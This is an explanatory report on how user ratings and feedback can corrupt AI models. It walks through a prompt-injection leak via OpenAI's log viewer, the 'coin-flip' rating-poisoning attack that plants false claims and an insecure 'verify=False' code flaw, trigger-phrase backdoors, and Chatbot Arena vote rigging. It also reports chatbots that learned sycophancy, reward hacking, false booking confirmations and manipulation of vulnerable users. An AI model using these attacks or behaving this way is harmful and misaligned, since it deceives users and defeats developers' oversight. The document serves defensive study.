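A report can also do harm before any training takes place. Somebody has to open the reported conversation to investigate it, and an attacker may have influenced the text that then appears on the screen. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes an attack of this type on the log viewer where developers who build on OpenAI's models can read past conversations. PromptArmor, a security company, built a mock version of a tool that banks use to check customers' identities. The attack ran as follows:

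1. The attacker put a prompt injection in material on the internet, and the tool collected it along with the customer's private details.
2. A user asked the assistant about the customer. The injected text made the model write a link to an image on the attacker's server, with the customer's details added to the end of the address.
3. A second model, which checked the assistant's answers, recognised the danger. The tool blocked the answer and flagged the conversation for review.
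4. A developer opened the conversation in OpenAI's log viewer. The viewer tried to display the image, and in doing so sent the whole address, including the customer's details, to the attacker's server.

The tool's defence had worked, but the data leaked because someone followed up the warning. In the demonstration, the leaked data included passport and financial details. The developer did not have to click on anything in the conversation, and the customer whose data leaked might never have used the assistant.

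A rating button can lead to the same result. Some products remove suspicious images from an answer before showing it, which may leave the reply odd or empty. The user may well give it a thumbs-down, and the developer may then open the original answer, with its images, in the log viewer. PromptArmor illustrated this with an answer from the AI search engine Perplexity that was missing its image and had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. PromptArmor did not show Perplexity leaking data, and it reported no real victims of the attack.

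Willison (2023) reported that OpenAI had begun to address the same kind of leak in ChatGPT in December 2023 by checking whether an image was safe before displaying it. PromptArmor's demonstration suggests that the log viewer still had no effective check of this kind two years later. Developers may give less thought to an internal page than to the product their customers see, even though the most suspicious conversations end up on the internal page. Displaying logged answers as plain text would prevent this leak, because the viewer would show the image's address without requesting the image.

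PromptArmor reported the problem on 17 November 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that handles such reports for OpenAI. Bugcrowd's staff asked several rounds of questions and closed the report on 4 December as "not applicable". PromptArmor then published its findings. OpenAI, which had not seen the original report, confirmed the vulnerability. On 22 January 2026 it reopened the case and indicated that it was working on a fix.

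## What do ratings do to a model when nobody is attacking?

Ratings from ordinary users can change how a model behaves towards everyone. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI believes that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably contributed. In a more controlled test, Meta found that giving heart emojis even modest weight changed its chatbot's tone and habits. Both cases show why an attacker might want to influence a model through its ratings.

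### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI trained it partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score its practice answers. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. What the model learns depends on how much weight the developer gives each signal.

The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

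A new signal can have this effect even if the old one stays exactly as it was. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the user signal gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.75 to 0.63. If its share falls to 70%, the flattering answer wins by 0.69 to 0.65. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI did not give its real ones.)

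OpenAI did not blame the ratings alone. The update also brought in fresher data and changed how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately, but each may have contributed to the problem once they were combined. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

The New York Times reported a narrower explanation in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to the article, OpenAI's teams examined the update and concluded that they had given too much weight to the exchanges that users liked.

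Before launch, the automated tests had generally looked good. The A/B test, the usual trial of a new version on a small number of users, had also looked good. Users preferred the answers of the winning candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said the model felt slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result.

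OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, so the testers had only an impression to support their doubts, while the numbers were favourable. The company launched the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said the idea "has potential". OpenAI also found that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On Sunday night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

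The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. OpenAI had trained the model partly to please users, and the test also measured whether users were pleased. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to flattery, flattery will raise the model's score in both training and the test.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the rollback restored GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Since GG was sycophantic without the new thumbs signal, there is reason to doubt that the signal was the only cause.

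GG may still have learned to flatter from other feedback. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it also taught its models using signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that in this update it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that an internal shift towards user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. People involved in the training told them that ChatGPT asked users to choose between two answers millions of times a day, and that the model learned from those choices. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Some had warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe.

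Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. This suggests that user ratings mostly changed the model's manner, which Meta also found.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

Meta's experiment gives better evidence about ratings than the GPT-4o update does, because its three versions differed only in how much weight the training gave to hearts. Han and colleagues used a reward model that predicted which answers would get a heart. They had chosen hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later.

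The reward model predicted hearts well. The researchers used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on their answers to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the scores with the hearts each version had received from real users. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. However, none of the ten versions had been trained directly to earn hearts.

The team then trained three new versions that differed in the weight on predicted hearts. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

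| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Answers containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Hearts are so rare that these gains are small in absolute terms. The baseline received about 1,000 hearts per million answers, the moderate version about 1,097 and the aggressive version about 1,280. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million, so its true gain may have been tiny. The interval should probably be wider, because the calculation treats prompts as independent even though one person may have sent many of them. The gain for the aggressive version is much more certain.

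Answers changed most visibly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. Their average length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

The aggressive version also began to end conversations for no good reason. It twice said goodbye to a user who typed gibberish, and in another example it answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

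The cause was users' harmless habit of leaving a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. As a result, a message containing "bye" in the training data was twice as likely as an average message to have a heart. Saying goodbye earlier does not make a conversation better, but it raised the predicted score. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model finds a way to score well without doing what the developer wanted. The 0.95 correlation did not rule this out, because the reward model could predict hearts accurately for chatbots that said goodbye at normal times and still become a worse guide once training rewarded the chatbot for saying it.

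Han and colleagues write in their introduction that hearts increased while the model maintained helpfulness and safety. But in their results, the aggressive version's helpfulness score fell by 16%, and safety scores fell somewhat for both the aggressive and moderate versions. They concluded that the moderate version struck a healthy balance.

The word "bye" was only twice as likely to get a heart, but it became almost four times as common in the aggressive version's answers. Nobody had planned this, and the researchers found the explanation by reading the answers and going back to the training data. An attacker would hope to create such an association on purpose, with a more harmful phrase.

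### Do people really prefer flattery?

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people reward it, but the evidence for this is mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people had chosen between answers. An AI grader marked how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In a check on 299 examples, the grader matched the majority of human labellers 92% of the time.

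The overall preference for agreement was weak. The collection most like product ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on the answers of competing models. Users chose the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of votes and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. In the rest, the two answers were equally agreeable. Much of the preference also appeared where agreement was right, such as when the user had stated a fact correctly.

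But the preference for agreeable answers was much stronger in some cases. When Chatbot Arena users made a moral or personal claim that the grader judged invalid, the gap between more agreeable and less agreeable winners grew from 8.6 to 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a collection of judgements by annotators in five countries, the gap for such claims was −2.3 points, so those annotators slightly preferred to see the user challenged. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that how a developer asks for the judgement may matter. A person voting for a favourite answer may choose differently from someone asked to think about values.

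These results make it less likely that ratings teach flattery simply because everyone enjoys it. A model could still learn flattery from mostly sensible ratings. If most users are right about most things, answers that agree with them will usually get good ratings for being correct, and the model may learn to agree whether or not the user is right. *Position* (2026), which calls for models that serve people's well-being, describes a similar problem with emotional support, where a model that learns to comfort people may also learn to endorse what they believe.

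Users may not notice when this happens. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than other people did, even when the user had described deceiving or manipulating someone. People who talked to a sycophantic model trusted it more, became more convinced that they were in the right, and were less willing to repair the conflict they had described. A sincere thumbs-up from such a person would reward the answer that had misled them.

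### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far such training could go. They could not ethically let a chatbot learn to harm real people, so a second model played the users. They mainly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training, in four settings:

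- In therapy conversations, users said that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and gave good ratings to encouragement.
- In ticket booking, the chatbot's booking tool always failed, but users could not see this and disliked hearing about errors.
- In conversations about a first risky step, such as trying a cigarette, users were undecided. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience and they rated later answers more highly.
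- In political conversations, users asked questions that revealed their opinions and preferred answers that agreed.

The simulated user rated each conversation on a ten-point scale. The researchers labelled the top sixteenth thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on those labels, and repeated the process with new conversations.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged drug use and violence in the therapy setting and agreed with extreme political views. It told customers that their bookings had succeeded, or tried to put them off the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one about three times the size of the Llama model.

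These first tests assumed that every user could be won over in this way, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers reran the therapy setting with a mixed population. Most users had backgrounds that suggested independence and gave sensible ratings. A minority seemed gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and rewarded it for encouraging them. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while it gave everyone else proper advice. Making vulnerable users rarer hardly changed how badly the chatbot treated them.

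In a plainer account of the study, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of such examples probably matters more than their share, since a model can learn about Paris without 5% of its training data being about Paris. Their method of choosing examples may also have increased the minority's influence. Only a sixteenth of conversations received a thumbs-up label, so if the researchers ranked all the conversations together, a 2% minority of users who gave top ratings could have supplied up to a third of those labels.

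Standard tests mostly missed the damage. On two sycophancy benchmarks and a toxicity benchmark, the trained models often scored about the same as before, and in the 2% case there was no difference. The benchmark questions did not contain the cues the chatbot had learned to respond to. Adding ordinary safety examples, even until they made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. It did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the problem was getting better.

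### The veto by an outside judge

The researchers also tried removing bad examples before training. *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback*, a workshop abstract of the study, calls this a veto by "external annotator feedback". In the experiments, the annotator was another model, GPT-4o-mini, which read each conversation and rejected it if the chatbot had behaved harmfully. The team tried five versions, including one with a written set of principles, one with a five-point harm scale, and one that used rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. The veto often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best and none solved the problem.

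Filtering the training data with a judge failed for different reasons in different settings. In the therapy and political conversations, the judge flagged most of the harmful answers and kept them out of training. The chatbot still learned from the milder ones that remained, because users rated slightly bad answers higher than good ones. Its answers became more harmful until the judge was rejecting almost every therapy conversation. Since the judge detected harmful answers fairly well, a developer could have used the rising rejection rate as a reason to stop training, or used the judge to block bad answers before users saw them.

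In the booking setting, the judge vetoed the false confirmations, so the chatbot learned to talk customers out of booking instead. The judge often accepted this, perhaps because a question about the weather sounds like ordinary advice. Customers might never notice this manipulation, whereas they would soon have discovered a false confirmation.

This is an early finding from small models that interacted with simulated users in situations where bad behaviour was rewarded. GPT-4o-mini is also a weak judge by current standards, and a better one might well spot the remarks about the weather. But it would not necessarily stop a chatbot from learning too much from mild examples, because the judge in those settings had already caught most of the serious ones.

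Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested part of this on a small, newer model, Llama 3.2 3B, which they trained on the scores of AI judges. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often when the judges' instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony than when the instructions played those values down. The difference was modest, even though the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect. Still, it means a developer cannot assume that an outside judge is free of the bias it is supposed to correct.

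In a separate test of 14 models, the researchers placed a profile of the user directly before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose by seven percentage points without any further training. Current models therefore already adjust how much they agree based on the information they have about a user. The researchers did not train a model on ratings from a mixed group of users in either experiment, so the experiments don't show whether the 2% result would hold for newer models.

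### What OpenAI has said since

OpenAI has continued to use user feedback. In its first statement, in April 2025, it said it would change how it collected and used feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In August, it said it had changed how it used feedback.

OpenAI also trained GPT-5, released the same month, directly against sycophancy, by scoring its answers on conversations like those in real use and using the score as a reward signal. According to OpenAI's figures, reported by the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus in *Egy korszak véget ér*, sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% in targeted tests, and early measurements of real use showed a fall of 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI already knew about this fault, and a sycophancy score would not have detected Meta's chatbot saying goodbye too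 early.

Some users thought GPT-5 was cold. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, it took account of people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues understood this to include one-click feedback, and reported that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of the approach. None of these statements gives the current weight of ratings in training, so outsiders can't compare their influence now with their influence in April 2025.

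OpenAI has also described a check that doesn't depend on ratings. Before it released GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, had the new model write its own final answer to each, and labelled the new answers automatically. It used this to estimate how often the model would produce disallowed content, but a developer could look for flattery or other changes in the same way.

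### Honest ratings and malicious ones

An honest rating reflects what the user thought of the answer, unlike a malicious one, which is meant to change the model. Honest ratings can still mislead a developer, because people like to see their opinions confirmed and usually rate an answer before they know how the advice turned out. They may also lack information. A customer who thanks the chatbot for a ticket that doesn't exist is judging the answer sensibly by what they can see.

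Checks for fake accounts do nothing about honest ratings, and would not have stopped the sincere falsehoods sent to Grok. Asking for the rating later could help, since the customer will have found out about the ticket by then, but it would hardly slow down an attacker, who can submit a false rating later just as easily.

To catch both kinds, a developer has to examine how the ratings change the model. One method, suggested by Han and colleagues for future training, is to count predicted hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness. A chatbot would then get no credit for saying goodbye to someone who had just said hello. The same rule would block a malicious rating if the helpfulness model gave the bad answer a low score, but that model, like a safety filter, could miss a single false statement.

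People who test the model by hand may notice a change that nobody thought to measure, as some of OpenAI's testers did. This helps only if they have the authority to stop a launch. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests looked good.

A developer can also compare the old and new models on the same real conversations, including those that users rated. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting answers to the kinds of prompts used in training, because general benchmarks may not contain whatever triggers the bad behaviour. The sample has to be large enough. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 1,000 conversations will include about 20 of theirs, which a reviewer could easily overlook among the other 980. If an attacker has trained the model to respond to an unusual phrase, the sample may not contain that phrase.

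## Can an attacker steer a model through its rating buttons?

Under laboratory conditions, a user who can only type prompts and rate answers can push a small model towards a false claim. Hilel and colleagues showed this in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025, extended in 2026). The effect was strong when the model had to choose between two answers, but usually weak when it answered in its own words. No attack of this kind on a commercial model is publicly known.

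### Asking the model to flip a coin

One of the researchers' targets was the "wag", an animal they invented. The attacker wants the model to tell people that wags exist. A model asked directly about wags will normally say there is no such species, so the attacker has no false answer to upvote.

The attacker tells the model to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the model should say that a wag is an animal from the African jungle, and if it lands tails, that a wag is not a recognised species. The attacker then gives the false reply a thumbs-up and the true reply a thumbs-down.

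In a second version of the attack, the prompt ends with the question "What is a wag?" The attacker hopes to mislead people who will ask that question without mentioning a coin, and including the question in the rated conversation helps link it to the false answer.

Models mostly follow the coin-flip instruction. GPT-5 gave the false sentence 43% of the time. Among small open models, the rate was 47% for Qwen 2.5-7B and 68% for Zephyr-7B, although Zephyr sometimes added other text. The researchers could not train GPT-5 on the ratings, so its result shows only that a strong commercial model will write such a sentence on request.

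As with Tay's echo command, the user supplies the words and the model repeats them. But a plain "repeat after me" would be much less useful to this attacker because of how training on ratings works.

### Why an even chance works best

Hilel and colleagues mainly used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), a training method that learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. For each rated answer, KTO compares the probability that the current model writes that answer with the probability that a frozen copy from before the training does. If the rating was a thumbs-up, KTO rewards the current model for making the answer more likely than the copy does, and if it was a thumbs-down, for making it less likely.

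Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which for one rated answer is:

loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

- f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down.
- r is the natural logarithm of the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the frozen copy.
- z measures how far the current model has drifted from the copy on that prompt overall.
- β controls how strongly a change in r affects the loss. The researchers set it to 0.1.
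- σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, using the formula σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

At the start of training, the model and its copy are identical, so r and z are both 0 and the loss is 0.5. If training then doubles the probability of an upvoted answer and z stays at 0, r rises to 0.69 and the loss falls to about 0.483. For a downvoted answer, the same doubling would raise the loss to about 0.517. The formula does not account for whether the answer is true.

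A simplified example with only two possible answers shows why the attacker wants them to be equally likely. Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability p and the true one with probability 1 − p. An upvote for the false answer pushes the model towards it by an amount proportional to 1 − p, because an answer the model already gives almost every time can't become much more likely. But the attacker can upvote the false answer only when it appears, which happens in a share p of attempts. The expected push per attempt is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p = 1/2.

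This product is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. An attempt with an even chance is therefore worth about 25 times as much as one whose outcome is almost certain. Downvoting the true answer as well doubles the expected push, so the best value of p is still 0.5.

An upvote teaches the model very little if the attacker uses "repeat after me", because p is already close to 1. If the attacker instead asks an ordinary question about wags, p is close to 0, and they might wait a long time for a response to upvote.

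However, the even chance saves the attacker time without making each rating stronger. If the attacker sits through 99 useless answers to get one false one, upvoting it pushes almost twice as hard as an upvote after a coin flip (0.99 against 0.5). Hilel and colleagues say their attack works by choosing prompts for which r starts near zero, but r is zero for every answer to every prompt at the start of training, so the coin flip changes p rather than r.

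The example shows why the attacker chooses the coin-flip prompt, but only an experiment can show how much the model changes. A real model can word its answer in many ways, and for the attack to work, what it learns from that prompt has to carry over to ordinary questions.

### What the training changed

The researchers trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 rated answers. The attacker supplied 200 of them (10%), and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers used in place of ordinary users' ratings. The researchers then asked the model which of two statements about the invented animal was correct, without mentioning a coin.

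Before the attack, Zephyr preferred the false statement on 5% of questions. Afterwards it did so on 51%, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had ended with the question. When the attacker could also write the model's answers, it did so on 97%. Its score on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who relied on such a test would not have noticed the attack.

The second set of targets was false financial news, such as a report that the S&P 500 share index had dropped 9% in a day. With 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, Zephyr chose the false news on 81% of questions. In a larger run, with 100 poisoned examples mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, the rate was still 73%, compared with 34% without poisoned data. The 34% rate was high because a small model has learned little about recent financial news and often guesses.

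The third target was a security flaw in computer code. The attacker asked for a program to fetch data from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and used the coin flip to determine whether it included the setting "verify=False". This setting stops the program from checking that it has reached the genuine server, so someone on the same network could impersonate the server and read or change the data. After training, Zephyr preferred the insecure code on 53% of two-answer questions. When asked to write a program itself, it included the flaw 60% of the time.

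The coding result is the most worrying of the three. After an attack that used only 200 poisoned examples, the model wrote the flaw into the code it generated, where a programmer in a hurry could easily miss it.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

A model that picked at random between the two answers would choose the false statement half the time, so a rate of 51% shows that Zephyr no longer favoured the true statement, but not that it had come to favour the false one. The 65% result is better evidence that the model had learned the false claim.

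A model may also pick a false statement from a list without ever making the claim itself. When Hilel and colleagues asked open questions such as "What is a wag?", the attacks on facts and news had little effect. Zephyr still gave its original answers when 2,000 of its 5,000 training examples were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. Their conference poster reports rates of 11% for invented animals and 8% for fake news with large amounts of training data.

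When the attacker could write the model's answers, the model repeated the falsehood in 93% of open-ended answers. Preference tuning can therefore teach a model new facts. The coin-flip attack is weaker because the model learns the false sentence as a reply to a strange request, and what it learns only partly carries over to plain questions.

Hilel and colleagues suggest that the coding attack worked better because the model could already write the program both ways and needed only a nudge towards the worse one. The attack to make it say that wags exist had to overcome its tendency to deny this. If they are right, attackers will find it easier to make an existing bad habit more common than to teach a model something new.

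*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap between the answers models prefer and the ones they write. The researchers poisoned 10% of the training pairs to try to make models express a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up. The models learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all the poisoned pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to their replies to new prompts.

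Those models were trained with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which Hilel and colleagues also tested. DPO learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss is −log σ(β × (r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ is for the preferred answer and r₂ is for the rejected one, so the loss falls as r₁ − r₂ increases.

With the same prompts and the same 10% of poisoned data, the attack was much weaker under DPO. Hilel and colleagues report 11% for two-answer questions and 5% for open ones. They don't make clear whether the 11% is the final rate or the rise from the starting rate, but either way it is far below the 65% they got with KTO. They nevertheless call the effects "comparable" and write in the abstract that the effects persist under both methods. It would be fairer to say that the attack had a small effect under DPO.

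One likely reason is that DPO rewards only the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected answers. A model can widen that gap by making the rejected answer less likely, without becoming much more likely to write the preferred one. An attacker's chances of success may therefore depend heavily on the training method, which users of a commercial chatbot usually don't know.

### Other limits of the experiment

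Nearly all the main results come from one small model, although the researchers cross-checked some of them on Qwen. The only targets were two invented animals, four pieces of false news and one coding flaw. Hilel and colleagues give the starting rate for the invented animals as both 0.05% and 5%. The smaller figure may be a probability of 0.05 with a percent sign added by mistake, and the 2026 version uses 5%.

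The attacker's training data was also cleaner than real feedback would be. According to the paper's appendix, a script built each record from a prompt, a sentence prepared in advance, and the attacker's rating. The researchers had checked separately that models do produce such sentences, but Zephyr's real replies sometimes contained extra text, and training on those might have worked less well.

Neither KTO nor DPO uses a reward model. Meta's project with heart emojis did, so a false rating could have affected the chatbot only by changing the reward model's predictions. The weights that Meta gave to helpfulness and safety might also have reduced the effect. The experiments don't show how well the coin-flip attack would work against a system with a reward model and these weights.

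Commercial developers may also filter out such conversations. A search for "flip a coin" would find the simplest version, but the researchers used other wordings too, such as picking a random bit or playing a game. Mixing wordings worked slightly better than using one for open answers and made no significant difference on two-answer questions. An attacker can therefore vary the prompt without weakening the attack, and outsiders can't tell which variations a company's filters would catch.

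### Does the share or the number matter?

The 10% poisoning rate in the main tests is the least realistic part of the design. If a chatbot receives 10 million ratings, an attacker would have to submit a million of them. But if the effect depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, a much smaller attack could work even on a very popular product.

Hilel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. In the fake-news runs, 100 poisoned examples were enough for a statistically significant effect, and adding thousands of ordinary ones did little to protect the model. They suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings are mostly about other things and don't counteract that effect.

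Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern in a different setting. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch, and added documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, every model learned to write gibberish after the trigger, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data.

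They also tested fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on example answers. They taught a model from Meta to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

Souly and colleagues studied an attacker who writes training text, whereas someone who rates answers can only choose among those the model gives. Their experiments did not include training on ratings, so they do not show that 250 malicious ratings could change ChatGPT. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the attack. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their attacks would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

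There are also no ordinary ratings to offset the attacker's examples with a trigger phrase, because the phrase appears nowhere else in the data. Similarly, no ordinary user has rated an answer about wags, an invented animal. But many people ask how the S&P 500 is doing, and some of them rate the answer. The fake-news runs probably included few ratings of correct answers to the same questions, because their ordinary examples came from a general collection. For a popular subject, the attacker's share of the ratings on that subject may matter a lot.

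*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), however, cites a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues showing that an attacker who adds false preferences to a dataset may need many of them to mislead the training.

Even if only the number of malicious ratings matters, the attacker still has to get enough of them into the training data. Suppose a developer has 10 million ratings and picks 100,000 at random for training. If 1,000 of the 10 million are malicious, only about 10 will be picked. Hilel and colleagues' main test used 200. To get that many into the training set, the attacker would have to submit about 20,000. At one a minute, that would take one person about two weeks without a break, so the attacker would probably use automated accounts.

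Developers don't always pick training examples at random, though. When Meta raised the share of hearts in its training data to 10%, an answer with a heart became about 110 times as likely to be picked as one without. This would have brought many more of an attacker's examples into training, although it would not have increased the attacker's share of the hearts.

### Rigging the votes on Chatbot Arena

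Votes on Chatbot Arena affect a public ranking without any training in between. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. A high rank is good publicity, so a model's developer has a motive to cheat.

The site scores the models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each model a strength and assumes that model A beats model B with probability e^a / (e^a + e^b), where a and b are their strengths. It chooses the strengths that best fit the votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing a handful of votes can change which models rank highest, so an attacker may not need many votes to change the ranking.

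The attacker first has to work out which model wrote which answer. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, asked "Who are you?", which revealed the model's family more than 90% of the time for each of the seven models they tried. However, the site throws out votes when an answer contains a model's name.

They therefore tried to identify models by their vocabulary. For each prompt, they collected 50 answers from the target model and 50 from other models, and trained a simple classifier on how often each word appeared. With well-chosen prompts, it recognised most of the target models more than 95% of the time. Questions about maths or coding and prompts in languages other than English worked best. The length of an answer also helped. A company that wants to promote its own model can identify it more easily, by logging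 everything the model writes and looking up the answers it sees on the site.

Word counts work less well when models write alike and the attacker uses varied prompts. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) trained a language model to tell the target's answers from those of other models and from increasingly close imitations. Given one answer from GPT-4o and one from another model, it identified GPT-4o's 91% of the time on prompts from the site, compared with 71% for word counts. In simulated attacks, using this model reduced the number of prompts the attacker needed by about 19%.

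Once the attacker recognises the target, the rest of the attack is easy. Huang and colleagues simulated an attacker who votes only when the target seems to appear, and always votes for it. The simulation used 1.7 million real votes and assumed that the attacker identified the target with 95% accuracy.

| Model | Change in rank | Malicious votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
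| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attack needs few votes, but the attacker has to submit about 60 prompts for each one, because the site picks models more or less at random and the target rarely appears. At one prompt a minute, moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet to first place would have taken 143 days of non-stop work. Any serious attack therefore needs automation, which gives the site a chance to detect it.

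*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid most of this waiting. A model's score depends on the strength of the models it has beaten or lost to, so a vote between two other models can also change the target's position. The simplest case is a vote against the model one place above the target, but the effect also spreads through models that neither of them has met recently. An attacker who identifies every model and chooses each vote to help the target could improve the target's rank with only hundreds of prompts. In one simulation, about 27,000 votes cast this way moved a small Microsoft model up 15 places, while ordinary voting moved it up one.

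Cho and Kim found a smaller reduction, but their simulated attacker still needed about 70% fewer prompts when it also voted against the target's competitors.

An attacker doesn't need to calculate the effect of each vote. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested a simple rule on about 100,000 real votes. The attacker votes for the target model if it appears, and otherwise votes for the worse of the two models shown. With up to 10,000 added votes, this rule raised some models by up to 15 places, and a slower method that recalculated the scores after each vote raised some by up to 20. Rises of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 added votes, or less than 2% of the total. The full site has many more votes, so each malicious vote would count for less there.

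*Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) cites an earlier study by Zhao and colleagues in which a similar proportion of bad votes, 10%, moved a model by up to five places.

Fleisig and colleagues also describe an attack that needs no false votes. If the target is unusually good at Amharic, the attacker writes every prompt in Amharic and votes honestly for the better answer. The site counts these votes like any others, so the target rises even though few users may care about Amharic. The attacker doesn't have to identify any models, and a check for dishonest voting would find nothing wrong, since only the choice of prompts would be suspicious.

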